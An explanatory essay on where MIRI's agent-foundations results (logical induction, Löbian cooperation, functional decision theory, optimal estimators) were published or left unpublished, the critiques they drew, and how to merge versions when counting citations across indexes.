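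The preprint of "Logical Induction" is more than 100 pages long, and the TARK paper is 15. The shorter paper presents the requirement that no trader should be able to exploit the market, and some of what follows from it, but the full proofs are in the preprint. The reviewers saw even less, because TARK asked for an extended abstract. According to PlanetKR's *CFP TARK 2017*, authors had to submit it by 12 April and would receive a decision on 20 May, which gave the programme committee 38 days to judge every submission. The committee could also see who had written what, since reviewing was not double-blind and authors could include their names, according to the announcement from ILLC, the logic institute in Amsterdam. TARK's acceptance is evidence that specialists found the idea sound and interesting. It is only weak evidence that anyone on the committee had checked the full proofs, though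 that is no reason to conclude they are wrong.

TARK let economists publish only a short abstract in the proceedings, with a link to a working paper elsewhere, because many economics journals won't take work that has already appeared in full. Entries in the same TARK volume can therefore range from a one-paragraph abstract to a complete paper.

"Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings" is Soares and Fallenstein's abridgement of their preprint "Toward Idealized Decision Theory". A counterpossible is a statement about what would happen if something impossible were true. Decision theory needs such statements when the agent is a deterministic program, because the program will output only one action and it is mathematically impossible for it to output another. Soares and Fallenstein examined one approach based on diagrams of cause and effect and another based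 on searching for proofs, and found problems with both. Formalizing counterpossible reasoning was still an unsolved problem two years later, when Soares and Ben Levinstein presented FDT to philosophers.

### Three journal articles

Journals took much longer than conferences. Critch (2016) posted his preprint on programs that search only proofs of limited length on 12 February 2016 and had revised it twice by the end of March. *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*, one of the leading journals in mathematical logic, put the journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), online more than three years later, on 2 April 2019, and included it in the last issue of that year. The article's permanent identifier, listed in the references of *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, contains the year 2017. The journal probably had the manuscript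 by then, in which case more than a year of the delay came afterwards.

Critch was answering a fair objection to earlier work on Löbian cooperation. MIRI's *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents* explains that some readers disliked the original work's reliance on infinite methods and suspected that not all of the results would hold on a real computer. A real FairBot has to stop searching at some point, and it might stop before finding the proof it needs, particularly since that proof is about another program's equally long search. Many people assumed that the programs would cooperate anyway. In his blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch wrote that he had never seen a satisfactory proof of this and was "honestly a little suspicious", since people sometimes fail to write up a result because it is false.

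Two FairBots do cooperate if the limit on their proof searches is large enough. This follows from Critch's version of Löb's theorem, which concerns a statement P(k) that depends on a number k. Suppose a formal system can prove that, for every large enough k, P(k) is true if it has a proof below a certain length. This length depends on k and must grow fast enough as k increases. Then P(k) is true for every large enough k, and the system can prove it. For FairBots, P(k) is the statement "two FairBots that search all proofs of up to k characters cooperate with each other", which meets the condition for much the same reason as in the original argument.

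Both the title and the abstract changed between the preprint and the journal version. In the preprint's abstract, Critch wrote of "powerful implications" for game theory and criticised earlier programs that cooperated only with exact copies of themselves. The journal's abstract instead states two theorems and mentions software for checking proofs as an application of the first. It still claims that the paper's programs can do better than the equilibria of classical game theory, but adds that they are "unexploitable" in the sense that they never cooperate while the other player defects.

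The references changed too. The version of the preprint from August 2016 cites 18 works and has passages on causal decision theory and the long-term future of AI. The journal article cites 11, on topics such as the lengths of proofs, ways of encoding formulas as numbers, and cooperation between programs. None of them is about causal decision theory or the risks of AI. Critch seems to have recast the paper as a piece of logic, and the referees will have judged it as one. Their approval is good evidence for the theorem, but they had no reason to consider whether it helps to make AI safe. (Critch also cites the preprint and the workshop paper on Löbian cooperation separately, so his one article gives that result two citations.)

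"Cheating Death in Damascus" also took about three years to be published. Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented it at a Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle at the end of May 2017. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted it, and the journal printed it in May 2020. MIRI mentioned that an earlier poll had ranked the journal second in philosophy for quality. Such polls measure reputation, but that is most of what a philosopher's colleagues go by, and few would dispute that the journal is among the best places to publish. The article is also the only presentation of FDT by its originators in a peer-reviewed journal, since another journal rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's longer paper.

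Its method is to find cases where the existing theories give answers that almost nobody would accept. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death is coming tomorrow. Death predicts people perfectly, decided yesterday which city to visit, and will kill the traveller only if they end up in the same place. The traveller can stay or go to Aleppo, but will die either way. In a variation by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, the traveller can buy a truly random coin for $1. Death can't predict how it will land, so letting the coin decide raises the chance of survival from zero to a half. Most people would buy it. But causal decision theory evaluates each option on the basis that nothing the traveller does now can change Death's decision. If the traveller values survival at $1,000, at least one of the two cities is then always worth $500 or more and the coin only $499, so the traveller should refuse the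 coin.

Soares and Levinstein's own example, "Death on Olympus", applies to more versions of causal decision theory. The traveller can also climb Mount Olympus, where Death may be waiting too. The climb costs $1,001, but anyone who dies on the mountain gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501.

| Traveller's choice | Death is there | Death is somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Aleppo or Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
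| Olympus | $500 | −$1 |

Wherever Death has decided to go, the traveller would be better off in either city than on the mountain. If Death is on Olympus, for instance, going to a city is worth $1,000 and climbing only $500. Causal decision theory therefore rules out climbing. But Death will have predicted the choice correctly, so travellers who go to a city get nothing, while those who climb get $500. FDT recommends climbing because it treats Death's prediction as another output of the traveller's decision procedure.

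Evidential decision theory also recommends the climb, so Soares and Levinstein needed a different example to argue against it. They took one from "Toward Idealized Decision Theory", the preprint that "Two Attempts" abridges. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She then gets a letter from an honest and accurate predictor, who sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is free of termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would be strong evidence that the house has no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, and FDT and causal decision theory both recommend keeping the money.

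Levinstein and Soares changed the abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* between the 2017 workshop paper and the 2020 journal version. In 2017 they wrote that the two existing theories faced "fatal counterexamples", and in 2020 they dropped the word "fatal". They also cut the last sentence, which acknowledged that a complete version of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms, the same gap that "Two Attempts" had tried to fill. In the body of the workshop paper, they had accepted that FDT can't succeed without such a theory unless someone finds another way to specify it. They got around the problem by choosing examples where FDT's recommendation was clear. Levinstein also became the first author, although MIRI's list still has Soares first. The journal version is 30 pages long and the workshop version 19, but the page formats differ, so this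 doesn't show how much new material there is.

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) took the longest to reach print. The first version of the preprint is from August 2016, the sixth from June 2019, and the printed article from August 2020. The paper begins with a car whose number plate reads 7614829. A friend who is bad at mental arithmetic offers ten to one that the number isn't prime. The frequency of primes of about that size, and the fact that this number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, suggest a chance of a little over 20% that it is prime, so the bet is worth taking, although it loses because the number is 271 × 28,099. The digits alone determine whether the number is prime, so the uncertainty comes entirely from a lack of time to work it out.

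Kosoy and Appel turn this into a definition. Take a yes-or-no question about a random input x, and let χ(x) be 1 if the correct answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P is a program that gives a number for each x within a reasonable amount of time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size k. It is optimal if, for every other program Q with the same kind of time limit,

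E[(P(x) − χ(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − χ(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over the random inputs and ε(k) is an error that shrinks very quickly as k grows. In other words, no rival that is equally short of time makes noticeably smaller errors on average. For some questions from cryptography, the best available estimator just answers ½ every time.

Kosoy and Appel proved that optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions, statements that get a value of about 0.3 are true about 30% of the time, the values of mutually exclusive events add up, and the values of independent events multiply. Proving that such estimators exist is harder. One theorem covers every problem of this type, but only if the estimator can receive a short hint. They call the construction "rather trivial", since the hint contains the best program. A more useful theorem covers problems for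 which it is easy to generate examples with roughly known answers. For these problems, the estimator tries all sufficiently short programs on the examples and uses the one that does best.

The printed article is 115 pages long and takes up 40% of its issue. The journal is specialist and less prominent than *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. It is also unusually easy to miss in a search because MIRI calls it the *Journal of Applied Logics*, dblp lists it as *IfCoLog Journal of Logics and their Applications*, and some bibliographies shorten it to "FLAP". This may be one reason the paper still looks unpublished to anyone who relies on MIRI's page. The article did give referees a complete theory to examine, unlike the short papers at LORI and TARK.

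### Workshop papers and boundary works

The original Löbian cooperation result appeared only in a workshop paper, "Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem", with Patrick LaVictoire as first author. The 2014 workshop was about agents that must cooperate without coordinating in advance, and was attached to the main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Critch's article is therefore the only archival paper on the core list about this result, though its main theorem is different. The core list has one other work in the same category, the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, which became a chapter in Springer's book *The Technological Singularity* in 2017.

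Two of the seven boundary works, "Corrigibility" and "Quantilizers", are AAAI workshop papers too. MIRI's page lists several more that are neither core nor boundary works, including Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares's "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals", on why agents with different goals would all seek resources. Workshop papers are easy to miscount as conference papers. For example, dblp numbers Soares's conference papers from c1 to c6, but two of these, "Corrigibility" and the one with Benson-Tilsen, are workshop papers. Both entries include the word "Workshop", but a program that counts only the codes would count them as conference papers.

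Three boundary works appeared in archival venues. UAI accepted "Safely Interruptible Agents" in the same year as the grain of truth paper. In 2018, Ryan Carey presented "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" at a conference on AI, ethics and society, and Armstrong and Mindermann's paper on inferring preferences appeared at NeurIPS, one of the largest and most competitive machine learning conferences. Including these three would raise the number of archival papers from 11 to 14 and make the venues look more impressive, because no paper on the core list appeared at NeurIPS or any conference of similar size.

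### Reviewed papers since 2022

At least four of the 16 works on the second list passed conference or journal review. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer published their theory of bounded inductive rationality at TARK in 2023, six years after logical induction appeared there. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* also passed conference review. The other two are Kosoy's papers from 2025. The bibliography page *Vanessa Kosoy* lists one in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and the other in the proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT).

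These are leading venues for the theory of machine learning. Kosoy's journal article is about "bandit" problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options, like a gambler choosing between slot machines, and gradually learns how well each one pays. Each option usually has fixed odds, but in Kosoy's version the learner knows only a range for the odds and, as is usual in infra-Bayesianism, plans for the worst case. The COLT paper applies the same idea to a wider class of decisions and gives a limit on how much a learner can lose by not knowing the best choice from the start. The bandit paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and took about a year to reach print, compared with four years for Kosoy's article with Appel. The published version added the subtitle "Representing Irreducible Uncertainty as a Zero-Sum Game". The bibliography page counts the preprint and the article separately,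 so its total of eight papers covers seven works.

The mix of venues has shifted somewhat. The AGI conference published four of the 11 older papers but none of these four, while learning theory venues went from no papers to two. Both of those are Kosoy's, so this is hardly a trend across the field. The other two papers continue older lines of work, on logical uncertainty and on cooperation between programs. Like the grain of truth paper and Critch's article, Kosoy's recent papers each offered reviewers a theorem on a question already recognised in the paper's own field, and reviewers could see its value without caring about agent foundations.

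The share of work that passes review has hardly changed. With duplicates merged, 11 of the 42 works on the core list (26%) are archival papers, compared with at least four of the 16 (25%) on the second list. The second figure will probably rise as more drafts are published. Only eight of the 11 core-list papers were in print at the end of 2017. The other three already existed as drafts and appeared in journals in 2019 and 2020.

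## Which results were never formally published, and why

Eight of the main works in agent foundations have never appeared in full in a journal or a conference's permanent proceedings.

| Work | First released | Form on MIRI's list | Nearest reviewed work on the core list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" | 2013 | Draft | AGI paper on the same problem, 2014 |
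| "Definability of 'Truth' in Probabilistic Logic" | 2013 | Draft | None |
| "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" | 2014 | Preprint | AAAI workshop paper, 2014; Critch's journal article, 2019 |
| "Logical Induction" | 2016 | Preprint | TARK paper, 2017 |
| "Functional Decision Theory" | 2017 | Preprint | "Cheating Death in Damascus", 2020 |
| "Embedded Agency" | 2019 | Preprint | None |
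| "Cartesian Frames" | 2021 | Preprint | None |
| "Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets" | 2021 | Preprint | None |

"Tiling Agents", by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, sets out the problem of trusting a successor's reasoning. "Definability of 'Truth'", by Paul Christiano and three co-authors, deals with a related limit in logic. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a rich enough formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. The paper shows that a system can still assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own probabilities if it tolerates an arbitrarily small error. "Embedded Agency" is a survey of open problems that Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant first released as slides and blog posts in 2018. "Cartesian Frames" describes a situation as a table, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns and the resulting worlds as entries. The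 same world can then be divided into agent and environment in several ways.

MIRI's publication list has no journal or conference version of any of the eight full papers. MIRI updated its entries for Critch's article and "Cheating Death in Damascus" when journals accepted them, so it would probably have updated the entries for these eight if they had been accepted too. But its entry for Kosoy and Appel's article is out of date, so it could have missed another late acceptance.

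With duplicates merged, the eight make up 19% of the 42 works on the core list. Thirty-one works (74%) have no archival version of any kind. These include all of the eight except logical induction, which has a short TARK paper. The other 24 are three preprints, a book chapter, and 20 reports, drafts and notes. MIRI probably never intended most of the reports for a journal. One could add the full paper on reflective oracles to the eight, since reviewers at LORI approved only a five-page version.

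### Papers that nobody seems to have submitted

Reviewers saw shorter versions of both the logical induction and Löbian cooperation results, and a journal article could have followed in each case. MIRI's list of revisions includes a fourth version of the full "Logical Induction" from December 2017, so Garrabrant and his co-authors were still working on it after the TARK conference. There is no public sign that they sent it to a journal.

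There is also no sign that "Tiling Agents", "Definability of 'Truth'", "Embedded Agency", "Cartesian Frames" or the paper on finite factored sets was ever submitted. This is weak evidence that they weren't, because journals keep submissions and rejections confidential.

Still, there is good reason to think the authors mostly didn't try to publish. In *2018 update*, a post written with other MIRI staff, Nate Soares (2018) said he knew of no venue in AI for a paper whose main message is that its authors used to be confused about something and are now slightly less so. Such a result often sounds obvious once stated, so it rarely impresses a referee. Soares apologised that his own papers for academic venues did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what had confused him. He also no longer spent much time on papers.

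Soares's example was logical induction. He was excited less by the particular algorithm or theorems than by having any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could write down a few years earlier. But TARK had accepted logical induction the year before, as a paper on logical omniscience. Suitable venues existed, at least outside mainstream AI, for authors willing to present a result as the answer to another field's question.

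### The rejection of "Functional Decision Theory"

The FDT paper is the only one of the eight with a documented rejection. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, wrote in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that he had refereed it for an unnamed philosophy journal. He recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already gone through one round of revision and still had serious problems. Schwarz thought their decision was understandable.

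Schwarz also thinks functional decision theory (FDT) is wrong, but he kept that separate from his verdict on the paper. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by making a one-time payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Under FDT, they should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice "insane", since the blackmail has already happened. He admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises, and says he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads in journals. He thought the paper made a significant point but did not meet his other three standards for publication: being clear, placing itself correctly in the literature and supporting its claims with coherent arguments.

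Schwarz's most basic complaint was that the paper doesn't make clear what an FDT agent is supposed to imagine. Take a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which the agent can see $1,000 in one box and nothing in the other. In ordinary English, if the agent took only the empty box, it would get nothing. But if FDT *recommended* taking only that box, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and put a million dollars in it. According to Schwarz, Yudkowsky and Soares often treat these as the same supposition, and he advised them to use only the second.

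But the second question involves counterpossibles, because FDT's output is mathematically fixed. In normal mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so from the false assumption that FDT recommends taking both boxes, one can prove both that the second box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Levinstein and Soares had acknowledged much the same gap in their 2017 workshop paper.

The gap also undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they could adapt a representation theorem that the philosopher James Joyce had proved for causal decision theory. Such a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility. Schwarz doubted that Joyce's theorem could be adapted, because it requires the imagined situation to obey the laws of probability, and a mathematically impossible one arguably doesn't.

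Schwarz also objected to the claim that FDT "outperforms" its rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares limited the comparison to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves or would behave. Schwarz thought they had tailored this definition to FDT. Defenders of causal decision theory would reply that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz then described a case in which FDT agents do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. So FDT tells him to have children, and his life is much worse than that of someone who follows causal decision theory.

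The paper didn't mention two similar proposals, Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and the one in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. Schwarz found the paper's criticisms of the two standard theories mostly unoriginal, superficial or mistaken.

Most of the replies defend the theory. One commenter on Schwarz's blog argued that nearly all his cases are impossible if the predictor is perfect, since a perfect blackmailer would never approach an FDT agent. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who are very reliable but can be wrong. He accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but thought it fairer to compare theories across many decision problems regardless of how the agent got into them. He said he couldn't prove that his test was better. The forum post *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* calls several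 of his criticisms unfair or wrong. Even if the replies are right about the theory, they do little to answer Schwarz's view that the paper failed mainly because its presentation wasn't clear and accurate enough.

This was a fairly good result for a rejected paper. Schwarz thought that a few more rounds of major revisions would probably have made it publishable, and he noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. A commenter on the essay *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* said that earning this verdict was a "genuinely exceptional achievement" for authors with no formal training in philosophy. The commenter had never heard of a non-academic getting into a top philosophy journal without an academic co-author. Soares did get into one with "Cheating Death in Damascus", which he co-wrote with a professional philosopher.

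### Results that MIRI kept private

In his November 2018 post, Soares also announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most new results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes this as the policy for its research overall, which included a newer programme of software experiments as well as agent foundations.

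One worry was that ideas for making AI easier to align might also make it more powerful. Soares thought MIRI should publish its ideas as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. This guards against rounding errors but doesn't make computers any faster. But the ideas might instead be like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though nobody needs to think much about it to run a program that recognises cats. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI had.

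He also gave more practical reasons. Researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-finished work also took time away from research. He compared MIRI's results to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electromagnetism, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations.

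Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. He thought MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback from outsiders and show donors that its work deserved support, and that other people might waste time rediscovering its results. MIRI had chosen mathematics in 2013 partly to win over academics, but Soares wrote that it was now aiming only at direct progress on alignment, not at influencing the wider field.

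This policy can't explain why the eight works lack full reviewed versions, because five were public before the announcement and MIRI released the other three afterwards. It might explain why some results aren't on the core list at all. Soares said in the same post that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, and that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." MIRI called the paper forthcoming in its fundraising post that year, but its publication list still doesn't include it. Secrecy may be the reason, but Soares's loss of interest in writing papers would explain it just as well.

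The policy also came too late to have caused most of the fall in MIRI's published output. It was announced near the end of 2018, and the core list had already shrunk from ten entries for 2015 to none for 2018, so the policy could at most have prolonged the decline.

### The case for and against journals

The easiest complaint to document is that journal publication is slow. The three journal articles on the core list took three to four years to appear. ILIAD's organisers point out that on an internet forum, feedback arrives within hours or days from whoever is most interested, and authors can correct a post at any time.

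Suitable referees are also scarce. The founders of the new Alignment Journal say that traditional journals often lack knowledge of the alignment literature and the problems behind it. They think machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term gains in capability and rely on rushed, poorly motivated reviewers. Publishing also affects the researchers themselves, and Soares wanted his colleagues to follow their own judgement without feeling pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. ILIAD's organisers report similar complaints that academic research is incremental and too concerned with credentials.

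Review within the community has had some of the same problems. ILIAD began in 2024 as a meeting of about 120 people in Berkeley, and its organisers decided to publish proceedings. They asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Releasing nine workshop papers took more than eight months. The organisers called the delay "silly" and set a target of two months for the next issue.

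The best argument for journals is that someone has to read the paper closely. The Alignment Journal's founders say that forum posts often get no deep expert review unless they are very popular. Forum readers could have noticed that the FDT paper ignored Fisher and Gauthier, but none of them had the job of checking. ILIAD's organisers report that some academics see alignment research as sloppy and prone to reinventing existing ideas. The organisers find substantial truth in many of the complaints from both sides.

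A journal also provides a stable record that people can cite and indexes can find. The Alignment Journal's founders argued in their announcement that preprints and forums avoid the delays of journals but give up certification of quality and institutional legitimacy. That loss matters most to readers who can't check a proof themselves, such as funders and researchers in other fields. Publishing outside journals may also affect who joins the discussion. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* notes that many people in the rationality community take FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists don't and had said little about it in public. That critique appeared on a forum, and Schwarz's appeared on his blog.

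However, much of what journal referees write is wasted because only the authors and editors see it. Schwarz's objections are public only because he made an exception to his usual practice. On a forum, everyone can read the criticism and answer it.

The case against publishing in journals seems strongest for early ideas, which change too quickly to be worth years of review. Soares's comparison with Faraday's notebooks suits those ideas well, but it is much less convincing for "Logical Induction", whose definitions and proofs a specialist could check.

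### Where the work goes now

Most recent papers still go to arXiv, and much of the discussion happens on the Alignment Forum and the related site LessWrong. Papers in ILIAD's proceedings also receive some review, but they count as workshop papers because authors may publish the same work elsewhere. For the second issue, from the August 2025 meeting, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful report and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses.

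The second issue includes a paper by Demski on updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT in which an agent follows whichever policy looked best before it saw any evidence. Demski asks when an agent using this theory would want to replace it with another. He proves that in certain "fair" problems, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as it trusts itself to follow its own advice. He also gives conditions under which that trust is justified. His definition of fairness addresses the question Schwarz had raised about FDT.

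In the public summary, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann warns that the theorems need strong assumptions, that the proofs may seem anticlimactic, and that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals. Readers would learn far more from these warnings than from the paper's acceptance alone. But Herrmann also co-wrote "Cartesian Frames", which Demski's paper builds on, so this is expert review from within the same small field. Demski credits another 2025 paper with the first published proofs on the question. The second list omits both papers, although their subject qualifies them for it. Adding them would bring it to 18 works, at least four of them archival.

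In *The Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that the archival journal of the same name was open for submissions. The journal's preferred topics include agent foundations and decision theory, and Kosoy is one of its eight senior editors. The journal seeks papers that improve understanding, even if they aren't strictly new, and welcomes failed attempts at formalisation if the authors can explain why they failed. This largely addresses Soares's 2018 complaint. The journal also pays its reviewers. Under one proposed scale, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early.

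It's too soon to tell whether the Alignment Journal can find enough good referees. In October 2026, its home page showed four papers under review, two of which had no reviewers yet. None of the four directly continued a result on the core list, although one recommended designs such as quantilizers.

Some of the eight older works could still appear there. The rules allow preprints, as well as longer versions of workshop and conference papers if those versions add something substantial. Restoring proofs that a conference paper left out isn't enough, so "Logical Induction" would have to qualify through results missing from the TARK version. "Embedded Agency" could also have trouble, because the editors reject surveys without "deep synthesis" before review.

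Philosophical work can now also be submitted to a free, open-access journal from LMU Munich that covers decision theory, formal epistemology and the philosophy of AI (LMU, *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions*, 2026). A paper on FDT there would be more likely to reach philosophers who don't follow alignment research.

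## Counting the citations

Many agent foundations results exist both as a long preprint and as a shorter reviewed paper, so anyone counting citations first has to decide which documents belong together. They then choose a citation index, search it for every version of each work, download the list of works that cite each version, combine the lists, remove duplicates and record the date. Adding the totals instead would count a paper twice if it cites two versions of the same result. It's best to finish the count in one index before repeating it in another. Otherwise a result can look popular just because its figure came from an index with wider coverage.

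### What each index covers

| Index | Where its data come from | Preprints | Workshop papers, reports and books | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Software that searches the web for scholarly documents | Yes | Widest coverage, including many theses | Occasionally |
| Semantic Scholar | Publishers, arXiv and papers found on the web | Yes | Many workshop papers, fewer books | Rarely |
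| OpenAlex | Crossref, online archives and other open sources | Yes | Uneven | Rarely |
| Scopus | Journals, proceedings and books that its owner selects | Left out of citation counts | Selected series only | No |
| Crossref | Reference lists that publishers send in | Not from arXiv | Only with a Crossref identifier | No |

Google Scholar usually finds the most citations, but it has no bulk download and no public list of what it covers, so nobody can repeat a count exactly. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex let anyone download the citing works for free, so they are more practical for a count that others should be able to check.

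For papers in well-known journals, the choice of index makes little difference. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found that, in top-tier journals, OpenAlex had 2.4% fewer computer science papers than Scopus, and the two databases were within 10% of each other for 74% of the institutions. Citation averages can also be close. *Analysing the coverage of the University of Bologna's bibliographic and citation metadata* (2025) found that in April 2025 the university's publications averaged 36.05 citations each in Scopus, 34.71 in its commercial rival Web of Science and 35.34 in OpenCitations, which uses Crossref's data. But each average includes only the publications that the index holds, so the works an index misses don't lower its average.

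Counts for individual papers differ more. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) compared OpenAlex and Crossref on 120,323 papers about transportation. OpenAlex had the higher count for roughly 59% of them and Crossref for about 7%, while 25% had the same count in both. The rest lacked a count in one index. The study attributes the gap to differences in which citing documents each index covers, and it used the higher count for each paper. That is a sensible shortcut for 120,000 papers, but the higher count is only a minimum, since each index may have citations that the other lacks. For a list of 42 works, combining the indexes' lists of citing papers is feasible.

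OpenAlex also loses references. The review *OpenAlex* (2025) describes a comparison of 16.8 million recent publications that OpenAlex, Web of Science and Scopus all index. OpenAlex had 586 million references for them, about a fifth fewer than Web of Science (725 million) or Scopus (727 million). One reason is that OpenAlex drops any reference to a document it has no record of. Scopus and Web of Science keep such a reference as a secondary entry, which still counts as a citation although a normal search doesn't return it. This difference matters a lot for the core list, because about half of it consists of reports, drafts and notes. If OpenAlex has no record of one of these, it loses every citation of it, even if it indexes all the citing papers. The review also found that OpenAlex had lost a reference to a book it did have a record of.

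Preprints are much less likely to be missing from OpenAlex. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) searched it for 3,084,686 preprints from arXiv and several other archives and found 98% of them. It matched them by DOI, a permanent identifier that a publisher or archive registers for a document.

Crossref is the main registry for publishers' DOIs, and its citation counts depend on publishers sending in their reference lists. Crossref's *Cited by*, a guide for publishers, warns that those who don't send theirs are likely to see counts at least 20% too low, because citations from their own publications will be missing. The undercount for agent foundations is probably larger, because arXiv registers its DOIs with a different organisation, DataCite, and Crossref's counts leave out citations from papers that exist only on arXiv. Most of the 16 works on the second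 list are so far known only as preprints, so Crossref doesn't count their citations of the older results.

### Merging the versions of logical induction

The logical induction result has at least five records that an index could treat as separate works. Garrabrant and colleagues released a full paper and an abridged one on MIRI's website, and the full paper is also on arXiv. The Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an archive for theoretical computer science, listed it as a report by the same five authors on 21 September 2016. The TARK paper followed in July 2017 under a new title, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), and has one DOI from the proceedings and another from its own arXiv entry.

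Software that matches titles won't connect the TARK paper to the preprint, because the titles share only the word "logical". Matching authors may not work either. arXiv's page for the TARK paper credits it to Garrabrant "and 14 other authors", although it has only five. arXiv's software probably split each author's name and address at the commas and treated the pieces as people. Somebody who knows that the two papers present the same result has to merge their records by hand.

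The reflective oracles papers have a milder version of the problem. The conference paper is subtitled "A Foundation for Game Theory in Artificial Intelligence" and the longer preprint "A Foundation for Classical Game Theory". Fallenstein and colleagues added a comment to the arXiv entry saying that it extends the LORI paper, so a human reader can tell that the two are versions of the same work, but an index that compares only titles and years might merge them or list them separately. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to using AI in research, notes that databases differ in whether they merge such records, and that merging them is itself a research problem.

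Once the versions are known, the arithmetic is simple. Let A be the set of works that cite the preprint of "Logical Induction" and B the set that cite the TARK paper. The number of works that cite at least one of them is

|A ∪ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|,

where |A ∩ B| is the number that cite both. The index scite has shown 9 publications citing the TARK paper, and a summary page for the preprint has shown 35 citations. If both counts were complete, at most 9 works could cite both versions and possibly none do, so the merged total would be between 35 and 44. scite also showed 16 "citation statements", the passages in which the 9 publications mention the paper. These don't belong in the calculation, because one publication can mention a paper several times.

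Even the range from 35 to 44 is uncertain, because the two figures come from different sources and neither has a known date. If the 35 is a few years old, the preprint has probably gained citations since. Every index also misses some citing works. Counting those, or citations of the abridged paper or the 2016 report, could bring the total above 44.

Correcting other errors lowers the total. The citing works can have more than one version too. If a draft cites the preprint and the published article cites the TARK paper instead, the draft is in A and the article is in B, and software will count one work as two. With enough cases like this, the true total could even be below 35. And if the source of the 35 has already merged the preprint with the TARK paper, the 35 already includes some or all of the 9, and adding them again would be double counting.

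Downloading both lists from the same index on the same day and comparing them entry by entry gives a firm count of the overlap, |A ∩ B|. For Löbian cooperation, that overlap would include Critch's journal article, which cites both versions.

### The counts so far

Few of the main results have a citation count with a stated index and date. A dash in the table below means that a search found no such count, though the work may still have been cited.

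| Result | Versions to merge | Citations, with index and date |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Full preprint, 2016 archive report, abridged report, TARK paper | TARK paper: 9 (scite, undated). Preprint: 35 (summary page, index and date unknown) |
| Löbian cooperation | 2014 preprint, AAAI workshop paper | – |
| Löbian cooperation with limited resources | 2016 preprint, 2019 journal article | Journal article: 3 (publisher's page, April 2024) |
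| Reflective oracles | LORI paper, longer preprint | – |
| Grain of truth | UAI paper, preprint | – |
| Functional decision theory | 2017 preprint | – |
| "Cheating Death in Damascus" | 2017 workshop paper, 2020 journal article | – |
| Optimal estimators | 2016 preprint, 2020 journal article | – |
| "Embedded Agency" | 2018 slides and blog posts, 2019 preprint | – |
| The seven boundary works | For most, a preprint and a workshop or conference paper | – |

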